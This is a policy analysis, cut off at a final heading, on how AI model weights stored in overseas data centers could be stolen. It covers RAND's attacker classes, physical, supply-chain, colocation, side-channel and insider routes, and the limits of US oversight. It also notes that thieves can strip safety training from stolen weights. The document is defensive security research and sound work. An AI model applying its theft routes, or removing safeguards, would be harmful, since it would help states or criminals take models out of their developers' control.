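# Protecting AI model weights from theft in countries where the United States has less oversight and legal authority

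## What model weights are, where they are held abroad, and who might steal them

American AI developers and cloud companies are placing advanced computing in data centers outside the United States, some of which hold the weights of their models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A company with a data center in Texas can call on American courts, police and counterintelligence. In a host country (the country where a data center stands), American authorities have less oversight and legal authority, while the host state has legal and physical power over the building. The security of the weights there depends on encryption, guards and staff, and on export rules and agreements between governments.

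### What a copy gives the thief

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out random. During training, the developer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode the model's abilities.

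The standard study of how to protect model weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organization, and draws on interviews with some thirty security and AI experts. It focuses on weights because they are the end product of the expensive chips, data and research that go into AI development. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Those prices are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is the reason to steal one. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the plan by which its layers connect. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks a thief might infer it from them.

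The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access to a model running on its own servers can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that protection is weak once the weights are stolen. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on defenses against state attackers, pointed out that thieves can remove such safety training.

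Once model weights are stolen, the developer cannot get the copy back, or withdraw or repair it as it could a model on its own machines. The theft leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice it, and the thief can duplicate the copy at almost no cost.

The files are large by everyday standards and small as physical objects. Take a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers), each stored in one byte:

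1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes two terabytes. Either version fits on one portable drive. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so the trillion is a round number for illustration, but RAND also assumed that frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, take up terabytes. RAND noted that this size helps defenders somewhat, since a terabyte crossing a network is easier to spot than a page of text. The techniques behind a model are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that an employee can give those away in a conversation.

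### Which work needs the weights on site

Training a model requires its full weights, because the chips update them at every step. During a long training run, developers also save complete copies at intervals in case of a crash, so the training site accumulates many versions of an unreleased model.

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. A site that runs inference for customers holds the whole model in its servers' memory, usually split across several chips. Developers also run inference for their own research, to test models, generate training material for the next one and write code. This also requires a full copy, often of the newest unreleased model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) therefore groups inference for research with training when it describes which foreign sites carry the most strategic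 risk.

A site that stores a backup holds a full copy of the weights, but no machine there has to read it, so the developer can encrypt the files and keep the key in the United States. A site that only forwards customers' questions to servers elsewhere needs no weights at all.

Companies gain by running inference near customers, who notice delay, but they can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. OpenAI trained its flagship GPT-6 Astra in Abilene, Texas, according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. If inference keeps growing faster than training, more sites near customers will need complete copies of the weights. Whether inference will keep growing faster is disputed. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, but also a joint report by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group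 Epoch AI that found the trend unclear.

### Who owns and runs the building

The operator is the company that runs a data center. It may be neither the data center's owner nor the company whose models run there. Brookings lists the operator's nationality among the factors that determine how serious the risk is.

In the simplest arrangement, a US cloud company owns and runs the site. It hires the staff, buys the machines and keeps the access logs, though local law applies to all of it. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud all have their own infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), which is promotional in tone, puts Microsoft's total commitment there at $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029.

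At other sites, a local company runs the data center for American tenants. Khazna, the data-center arm of the Emirati technology group G42, had 30 live data centers in August 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The contract determines what the tenant and the landlord each control. A tenant's engineers may administer the servers from another continent while the landlord's employees control the doors, power and cooling, so people the AI developer did not hire can stand next to the servers.

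In colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in one building, so each company also shares the building with strangers, including the other tenants' technicians. Real projects mix these forms. In what RAND calls on-premises deployment, a separate organization runs the model independently of its developer. The developer has handed over the weights and depends on that organization's security.

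### How much is going up abroad

Most advanced AI computing is still in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the US share at around 75 percent in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. It forecasts that the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide.

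Companies go abroad mostly for speed. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life, more than doubling its electricity price would. A typical large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE's lead over the United States is only about two months, and the estimate leaves out the war with Iran. Adding a year's delay, higher construction costs and war insurance moves the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries in the model.

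The best-known foreign project is Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, which reports often confuse with the larger site around it. That site, the UAE-US AI Campus, is planned to hold up to 5 gigawatts of data centers. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes the two and reports that the cluster, at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centers now in the country. The commonly cited cost of more than $30 billion comes from the UAE's AI minister. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, quotes the minister as speaking of the campus, so it is uncertain how much construction the sum covers.

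Stargate UAE was probably close to opening in late October 2026, though it seems nobody had publicly shown it to be in operation. In May, the Emirati ambassador in Washington said that the first AI chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", as reported in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August, a Khazna executive told Khaleej Times that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed, that installation inside was under way and that customers would get their capacity before the end of the year. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished. On 27 October, The National reported that the 200 megawatts were still expected that year, but called the progress unclear and said that everything beyond the first phase was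 still only planned. American cloud providers' own sites in the country have been serving customers for longer.

The plan for the rest has changed. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Gulf, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Emirates will replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. This makes sense against drones, but it could leave more copies of the weights to guard, because every site that runs a model on its own needs a full copy.

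### RAND's attackers and the defenses meant to stop them

Whether a site is secure depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the resources of a single operation. To each class it matches a security level, SL1 to SL5. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues carry over unchanged, are these:

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Matching defense |
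|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No prepared tools, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
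| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

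The difference between OC4 and OC5 matters most for planning. RAND believes that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of targets a state wants most. A developer with valuable weights should therefore treat OC4 operations as a routine threat. It should also expect an OC5 operation if a government wants its model badly enough.

At SL1, a company has roughly the protection that comes with modern commercial software and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 adds established good practice, such as keeping weights only on servers and encryption keys in a management system, but does not account for threats from the company's own employees. SL3 addresses those threats by letting only a few people reach the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. From SL4 on, defenders no longer rely on ordinary software and general-purpose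 hardware at critical points, and build these limits into specialized equipment. SL5 adds a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use. The required number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND makes more cautious claims about the higher security levels. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that defending an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state was infeasible with off-the-shelf products. This complicates inference abroad, because a site that serves customers has to be connected to them.

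The experts behind the scale disagreed about its upper end. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defense would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There is also no public audit of which security levels companies have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4. That informal estimate is now well over a year old.

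The scale also has a gap for sites abroad, because RAND mostly considers a foreign state breaking in secretly from outside. RAND warns that organizations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations within their own borders.

### Why theft has become more attractive, and whether it has happened

Brookings lists foreign intelligence services, nonstate groups and insiders as possible thieves. China gets the most attention. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April that China's motives for stealing American AI were limited until recently (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

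Lohn said the main change was that leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. In 2025 an AI system from the company XBOW beat every human to top the leaderboard of a program that pays for discovered software flaws. Anthropic then built Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. At the time of the testimony, only selected partners had early access to it, through a program called Project Glasswing. Lohn argued that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. He added that the AI companies hold lists of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet. He also said stolen technology could help China's industry and hurt American sales.

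Only part of this applies to a data center abroad. The weights don't contain a list of vulnerabilities, and a company has no need to keep one at a site that serves customers in the Gulf. But someone who wants to run a withheld model does have a reason to steal its weights, and that motive is strongest for the models that a developer considers too dangerous to release.

Lohn himself called China's incentives mixed. In his account, American companies race to build the most capable system, while China tries to spread cheap, freely available models that are good enough for many uses. Its government blocks American AI services at home and has encouraged domestic chips even when that meant shortages. It also has reason to distrust a foreign model, which might carry hidden triggers. Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year, so a stolen model would lose much of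 its edge within months, though an intelligence service with a list of targets could still find that half-year very valuable.

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. According to Lohn, the accusations that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have made against China concern distillation, which means asking a model many questions and training another model on its answers. Distillation copies some of the model's ability but doesn't take its weights. It also requires access to the model, so it can't be used on one that the developer keeps to itself.

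But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time were permanently leaked. It cites press reports on a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks came from copies that the developer had given to outsiders.

The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running state intrusions go on for years before the victim finds them.

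## How a foreign location makes theft easier

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights, and groups them into nine categories. Most have precedents. RAND looked for a real attack that used each method, and where it found no public example, it relied on experts who considered the method likely or knew of secret cases. RAND did not sort the list by country, but about half of the methods become easier, cheaper or less risky when the data center is abroad.

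| RAND category | Methods | Easier abroad | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 0 | Software has the same flaws everywhere |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | Attackers trick staff and guess passwords from a distance |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | Login and encryption software is much the same at every site |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 1 | Each new site may hold another, less protected copy |
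| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 0 | Attackers go through the AI software or the model's public interface |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 3 | Wiretaps and leaked signals usually require someone nearby |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | 7 | Attackers have to reach the machines, or the devices that staff carry |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 2 | Local firms supply equipment and services; the software code comes from elsewhere |
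| Human intelligence | 5 | 5 | The host state has power over local staff and companies |

That makes 18 of the 38 methods, though other people could reasonably sort a few of them differently. For instance, a fake login page aimed at a foreign operator's staff is an ordinary credential attack, but those staff would have no access if the foreign site didn't exist. The total also gives every method equal weight, although attackers use some constantly and others hardly ever.

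Some serious threats hardly depend on where the servers are, so keeping every data center in the United States would not prevent them. A hacker who breaks into the developer's American offices over the internet, or steals an engineer's password, gets the same access whether the servers are in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Mistakes can also happen anywhere. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that gave more permission than intended.

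The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about how feasible the digital attacks are. Their answers varied widely on the last four categories in the table, which contain 17 of the 18 methods that get easier abroad, although they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They also agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do.

### Reaching the machines

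Someone with physical access to a server can usually get information out of it. RAND warns that encryption alone does not prevent this, because an intruder can leave behind a device or program that captures the password or key when an authorized person next logs in. One visit can therefore give an attacker lasting access.

In the United States, a foreign intelligence service has to arrange physical access to a data center in secret, and its agents risk arrest. A government hosting a data center controls the local police, so its officers can enter openly on the pretext of an inspection, stay as long as they like and bring specialists. Some security chips have physical defenses against tampering, which RAND considers difficult to defeat but within the reach of skilled states. A host government that can take a machine to a laboratory also has time to work on defeating these defenses.

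A host government can also send soldiers to seize a data center. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the military ordered soldiers to break into data centers across the country, and they held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND expects a military takeover to have enormous costs and to provoke retaliation. The costs are probably lower for a government that seizes a building on its own soil, since it doesn't have to invade another country. But a seizure alerts the developer, so a government that wants to avoid a public dispute would probably steal the weights covertly.

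The host country also controls its border, and American engineers who travel to a foreign site carry laptops and phones through its airports and leave them in its hotels. RAND notes that states often gain access to travelers' devices at airports, sometimes under the guise of a security inspection. It cites press reports that the contents of US Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop were believed to have been copied during an official trip to China in 2007. The United States also uses its border to seek access to devices. Its officers once detained a NASA employee returning from Chile and pressed him to let them search his work phone.

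A third state, such as China working in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, gains less from the location than the host government does. It has no police powers there and may have to hide from the host's counterintelligence service as well as from the operator. Its advantage depends on how good that service is and whether the host wants to stop it. Where the host is weak or indifferent, the third state can get people close to the building at less risk than in the United States. RAND also notes that a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to break into a poorly protected site, with almost no risk to itself.

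### Altered equipment and the operator's own systems

At a foreign data center, local contractors often install and repair the generators, cooling systems, cables and door locks, and the AI developer may know little about these contractors. Attackers can use such equipment to reach a company's network. In 2013, they got into the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

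*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that attackers could tamper with data center equipment before anyone installs it, and describes parts made in China as especially risky. American data centers also use Chinese parts, so China could do this without a foreign site. A foreign location mainly helps the host state, which can intercept a delivery or place its own people in the repair firm. Another state can try the same through a local supplier, but it would first have to recruit or deceive that supplier.

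The operator's management network is a more direct route. Technicians use it to monitor, restart and repair machines, and it is usually separate from the main network, which carries customers' data. IAPS lists it among the ways a thief could move weights out of a building. A developer might watch the main network closely and still miss data leaving through the management network, particularly if a local company runs it.

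The host state can use the site's management network with the operator's help, or by recruiting one of the operator's employees. A third state can hack the operator. In a similar attack in the United States, hackers based in China used a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor to break into the Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal employees' background checks. The breach affected tens of millions of records. How much easier a foreign location makes this kind of theft depends on who runs the site. An American cloud company with its own building in the Emirates can control the management network itself, while a company that rents from a local operator may have to trust the operator with part of it.

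### Neighbors in the same building

An attacker may also rent space in the same data center. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) argues that this arrangement, called colocation, lets Chinese companies get within inches of American AI systems. Shah is a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who worked as an AI engineer for the federal government.

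Shah and Feldman's argument starts with the shortage of data center space in Southeast Asia. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions on facilities there, and American companies are looking for room too. Vacancy is close to zero, so tenants take what they can find, and landlords seldom reveal who else is in the building. Technicians, many of them local contractors on short-term jobs, constantly swap servers. A tenant or technician who visits regularly could get past the door cards and cameras, then leave a listening device near another company's machines or replace a part with an altered one. Shah and Feldman think this is possible anywhere but much easier overseas, where American oversight is weaker.

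Spies who get close to a machine can sometimes steal secrets by picking up the signals it leaks. RAND cites a case in which the CIA studied the signals from an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Computers also leak information through their power use, sound and radio signals. Many experts doubt that anyone could copy a whole frontier model this way, because the weights are so large and the leak is so slow. But an encryption key is short, and whoever has it may be able to decrypt weights obtained by other means. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room using $3,000 of equipment. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and notes that secret chip designs make this hard for independent researchers to check.

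Shah and Feldman give two figures for the scale of the problem. They write that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and for roughly a fifth of its computing capacity. The first matches a forecast in ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024), which expected 5,544 colocation sites among 6,111 public data centers by the end of 2025:

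5,544 ÷ 6,111 = 90.7 percent

ABI Research's 90 percent figure is weak evidence about where AI models run. It counts buildings, so a small server room for local businesses counts as much as a huge cloud campus. It also leaves out data centers that companies run only for themselves. ABI defines colocation to include any space that an owner rents to third parties, so a site can qualify without having several tenants.

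The second figure is more reliable. According to CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*, which uses data from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, colocation accounted for 20 percent of data center capacity at the end of 2025. The largest cloud and internet companies had another 22 percent in buildings they leased and 26 percent in buildings they owned. The remaining 32 percent belonged to companies that run their own data centers. The 20 percent excludes the largest companies' leased space, so it understates how much computing happens in buildings owned by someone else. But a company that leases a whole building has a landlord without sharing the space with other tenants. The 20 percent also covers all kinds of computing, not just AI.

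There is better evidence that the arrangement is more common outside the United States. Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* (2025) shows that sites owned by the largest cloud and internet companies make up much more of the capacity in the United States than in Europe, the Middle East, Africa or the Asia-Pacific region. McKinsey's *Colos* estimates that colocation companies could build more than 70 percent of the capacity that serves Asia-Pacific demand by 2030. An American developer that expands there is thus more likely to have a landlord.

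None of these figures shows how often a frontier model's weights are stored in a building that also has a Chinese tenant. Shah and Feldman give no example of this, and the scenario they describe, in which a company trains its most advanced model one rack away from a Chinese competitor, is probably unusual. IAPS describes frontier systems as running on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips in specialized data centers, which leaves little room for other tenants. Smaller groups of servers that answer customers' questions also hold the weights and are more likely to be in shared buildings.

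Shah and Feldman also warn of software flaws that let one tenant see into another's systems. In an example RAND gives from January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including model weights. The flaw only worked between programs on the same machine, so a developer that rents the entire server avoids it, but still shares the building's power, cooling and technicians with other tenants.

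The neighbor's main advantage is that it has an excuse to be there. It has no police and cannot order the landlord to do anything. Its access is most dangerous when it works for a government that has specialists and equipment. Shah and Feldman stress that Chinese companies are subject to China's intelligence laws.

### Recruiting the staff: the Twitter case

In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia obtained private information about its critics from inside Twitter's San Francisco office. The case shows that a foreign government can obtain a company's data even when the servers are not on its territory.

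Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2014 he met a Saudi official in London, who gave him a luxury watch that Abouammo valued at $42,000 when he tried to sell it online. After the meeting he began looking up private information about several accounts, including that of an influential critic of the royal family. In February 2015 the official sent $100,000 to a bank account in Lebanon in the name of Abouammo's father. Another $100,000 arrived after Abouammo had left Twitter, with an apology for the late payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* describes this evidence, which prosecutors presented at trial.

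In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the former Twitter employee's conviction for falsifying a document, because he had done so in Seattle but prosecutors tried him in California. The ruling did not affect his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

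The second employee, Ali Alzabarah, never stood trial, so the allegations against him remain unproven. Investigators believe he looked up the private data of more than 6,000 users in 2015. One of them was Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident close to the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019). Saudi police had also sent Twitter emergency requests for information on at least 33 of the usernames, according to Star-Advertiser's *Saudis recruited Twitter workers to spy on critics, U.S. says*. The state was apparently seeking information on some of the same people through both official requests and an employee.

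When Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah, he said he had been curious. They suspended him, took his work laptop and had him escorted out. That evening he met a handler, and they called a Saudi official and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles, according to BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* that he resigned by email on the way and soon had a job in which he kept working for the kingdom.

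Both men used the access that came with their jobs, and an employee at a data center could do the same. Copying weights is harder than copying user records because weights take up terabytes, while user records are small enough to read on a screen. A well-run site also gives few people access to the weights. A recruited technician might be more useful for letting someone in, connecting a device or looking away during a repair.

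When prosecutors announced the case, they mentioned money and other benefits but not threats. A host state can also threaten people. RAND notes that governments may be able to jail people and that attackers also pressure friends and relatives. A technician who lives in the host country with his family has reason to take such a threat seriously, and he can't easily ask the FBI for protection. The host state can also get its own candidates hired, and careful vetting helps less if the vetters rely on local records and references.

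A third state can bribe staff as easily as the host country can. It can also threaten technicians who come from its territory or have relatives there, and RAND cites reports that China intimidates exiles and other people abroad on an unparalleled scale. Recruits may not know whom they are working for, because the recruiter can pretend to be a journalist, a business partner or an activist. Another tenant in the building can easily meet the staff and offer bribes, but it needs a government's support to use most of the other methods.

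RAND's human intelligence category also includes pressure on whole companies. For example, an investor might promote a partnership that gives an outside institution legitimate access to a company's systems. A host government may be the operator's investor, customer, landlord and electricity supplier at the same time, and it might also have the legal power to order the operator to cooperate. With either kind of leverage, it would not need to recruit anyone in secret.

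Location also affects whether an insider faces prosecution afterwards. Abouammo stayed in the United States and went to prison, while Alzabarah escaped prosecution by leaving. An insider who steals weights for the host state from a site in his own country would not need to flee, because he would already be in the country he stole them for.

### Are American data centers any safer?

One objection is that states can also steal weights from American data centers. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a 2025 report by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The brothers spent a year on it and, with former special forces members who specialize in cyberespionage, visited a leading American company's data center. They concluded that neither existing data centers nor AI companies were secure enough to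 stop a state from stealing weights. They told Perrigo that the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to the same attacks.

The Harris brothers also heard that someone had attacked an American company's AI data center and stolen intellectual property. They did not name the company, and Perrigo does not say whether the stolen material included weights. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses that could allow such a theft, one of which OpenAI had left unfixed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and Perrigo saw only a redacted version of the report, so outsiders can't check the details.

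IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and found that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It adds that foreign hackers frequently break into high-security government systems. Even ordinary criminals have broken into American data centers. RAND cites one in Chicago where robbers overpowered the guard and stole servers in the fourth break-in there in two years.

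Being in the United States does not guarantee that a data center is secure, but IAPS still expects data centers outside the West to be "especially vulnerable", and the reasons above support this. A foreign location helps the thief most when the thief is the host state. Its agents can work openly at home, with the support of the police and legal power over the staff, none of which they would have in the United States. A foreign location helps a third state less, by an amount that depends on the host, and it may not help a hacker who works entirely over the internet.

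How much a foreign site adds to the total risk also depends on how good security is in the United States. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a determined attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model from the developer's American sites and a 20 percent chance of stealing it from a foreign one. If the two chances are independent, the total chance of theft is:

1 − (0.50 × 0.80) = 0.60, or 60 percent

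The foreign site adds 10 percentage points. Now suppose the developer improves its American security until the chance there is only 5 percent:

1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.24, or 24 percent

The same foreign site now adds 19 percentage points to the risk and accounts for most of it. In reality, the chances of theft at the two sites would not be independent, since one stolen password might work at both. Still, the weakness of American sites is a poor reason to ignore location. If security at American sites improves as IAPS and the Harris brothers want, foreign copies will account for a growing share of the risk unless their protection improves too.

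The host state also has reasons not to steal the weights. A government that wants American chips and investment could lose both if it were caught, and in a friendly country that risk probably protects the weights better than any physical security measure. The risk deters the host less if it thinks nobody will find out, and the FBI may need the cooperation of the government it suspects to investigate a theft.

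## What US authorities can see, compel and do at home and abroad

If someone steals model weights in Virginia, the FBI can subpoena records, search the building with a warrant and arrest a suspect. At a foreign site, American authorities have less visibility (knowledge of what is happening there), less legal authority (power to give binding orders about the site) and less operational freedom (ability to send in their own people to search, arrest or help). These limits can occur separately, so the United States might know who took the weights and still be unable to arrest that person.

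| Loss | Power at home | Legal basis | What remains abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports of breaches | Few binding duties for AI companies | Voluntary reports, if the company finds out |
| Visibility | Inspections of controlled goods and records | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | End-use checks, with the host's consent |
| Visibility | Counterintelligence on staff and neighbors | FBI authority; orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Spying under looser American rules; tips from the host |
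| Legal authority | Warrants and subpoenas | Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure; Stored Communications Act | Orders for records that a company under US jurisdiction controls |
| Legal authority | Foreign-investment review | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act | Little, unless the deal involves an American business |
| Legal authority | Limits on adversary equipment | Executive Order 13873 of 2019 | Conditions in contracts and export licenses |
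| Operational freedom | Searches and arrests | Warrants from a federal judge | Requests to the host's police; extradition |
| Operational freedom | Sweeps for hidden devices, help after a breach | Consent of the company that controls the space | The same help, if the operator and the host allow it |

### What American agencies can know about a foreign site

In late 2024 Konstantin Pilz, a researcher who studies AI chips and data centers, told Transformer that China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained abroad, partly because US intelligence would be less able to investigate and prevent theft there. He is probably right, but US law restricts spying less abroad than at home, so surveillance law isn't the cause.

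The government normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap a suspected foreign agent in Virginia for intelligence purposes, and it must show probable cause that the person works for a foreign power. If the target is a foreign technician in his own country, American agencies can intercept his calls from outside the United States without a judge's approval. They would still need a court order to target an American citizen at the same site. The constitutional limits on searches are also weaker abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American drug agents searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico without a warrant.

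The obstacles are mostly practical. In Virginia, the FBI can interview a technician's colleagues, subpoena his bank and look up who rents the neighboring racks. In the host country, it has at most a few officers at the embassy, who have no police powers. Intelligence agencies can do more there, but they have to choose their targets and will rarely choose a maintenance contractor before something goes wrong. Spying on a friendly country's companies can also damage relations with its government if it finds out. Prosecutors often can't use secret intelligence in court without revealing how the agency got it.

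American authorities also miss a lot at home. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government. The company made that judgment itself, although the FBI has more information about foreign spies.

Lawmakers have filled only part of this gap. In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies in critical sectors to report major incidents within 72 hours. The requirement takes effect only once a federal agency has completed the detailed rule. Before that rule was final, IAPS urged the government to make sure it covered AI data centers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report some incidents, but it covers the theft of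 weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A quiet theft by an intelligence service would probably not count.

Even a company with good access to its own systems can miss theft by an insider. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI supercomputers to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China promoting his own company.

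The FBI therefore learns much of what it knows about a breach from the victim, wherever the servers are. If an American company runs the foreign site, keeps its own logs and calls the FBI, agents may learn nearly as much on the first day as they would about a breach in Virginia. They lose much more visibility when a local company holds the door logs and camera footage, because even the AI developer may not know what happened.

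Inspections could replace some of this knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, sends officials abroad for end-use checks, to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and that its owner uses it as declared. These officials cannot enter a foreign building without the host government's consent. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a host government obstructs a check for 60 days, BIS can begin to restrict exports to the company concerned, and after another 60 days it can move the company to its main blacklist. This gives a government that wants more American chips a good reason to cooperate.

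End-use checks are a poor way to detect the theft of model weights because they are designed to find missing or misused goods. An inspector can count chips and compare serial numbers, but every chip will still be there after someone copies the weights. To find signs of copying, the inspector would need access logs, network records and time with the staff. A check could still be useful before a theft if it uncovered an undeclared tenant or an unlocked cage.

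### Power over owners and equipment

The US government can influence who owns a data center in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and of some property near sensitive sites, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. In 2024, for example, US officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, according to Shah and Feldman. If a Chinese company buys a data center in Malaysia from a Malaysian owner, the committee has no authority over the sale, even if American models run in a data center next door.

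The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign adversaries' technology inside the United States. It drafted a rule against the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026. According to Shah and Feldman, the administration wanted to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earths.

Losing this power abroad makes little difference for now because the rule never took effect, so it doesn't protect American data centers with Chinese cooling equipment either. Washington could revive the rule for sites at home, but for sites abroad it would have to persuade the host or attach conditions to something the host wants. Shah and Feldman recommend that companies abroad at least know who their neighbors are, which they can do through their leases without any new law.

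### Making law for conduct abroad and enforcing it there

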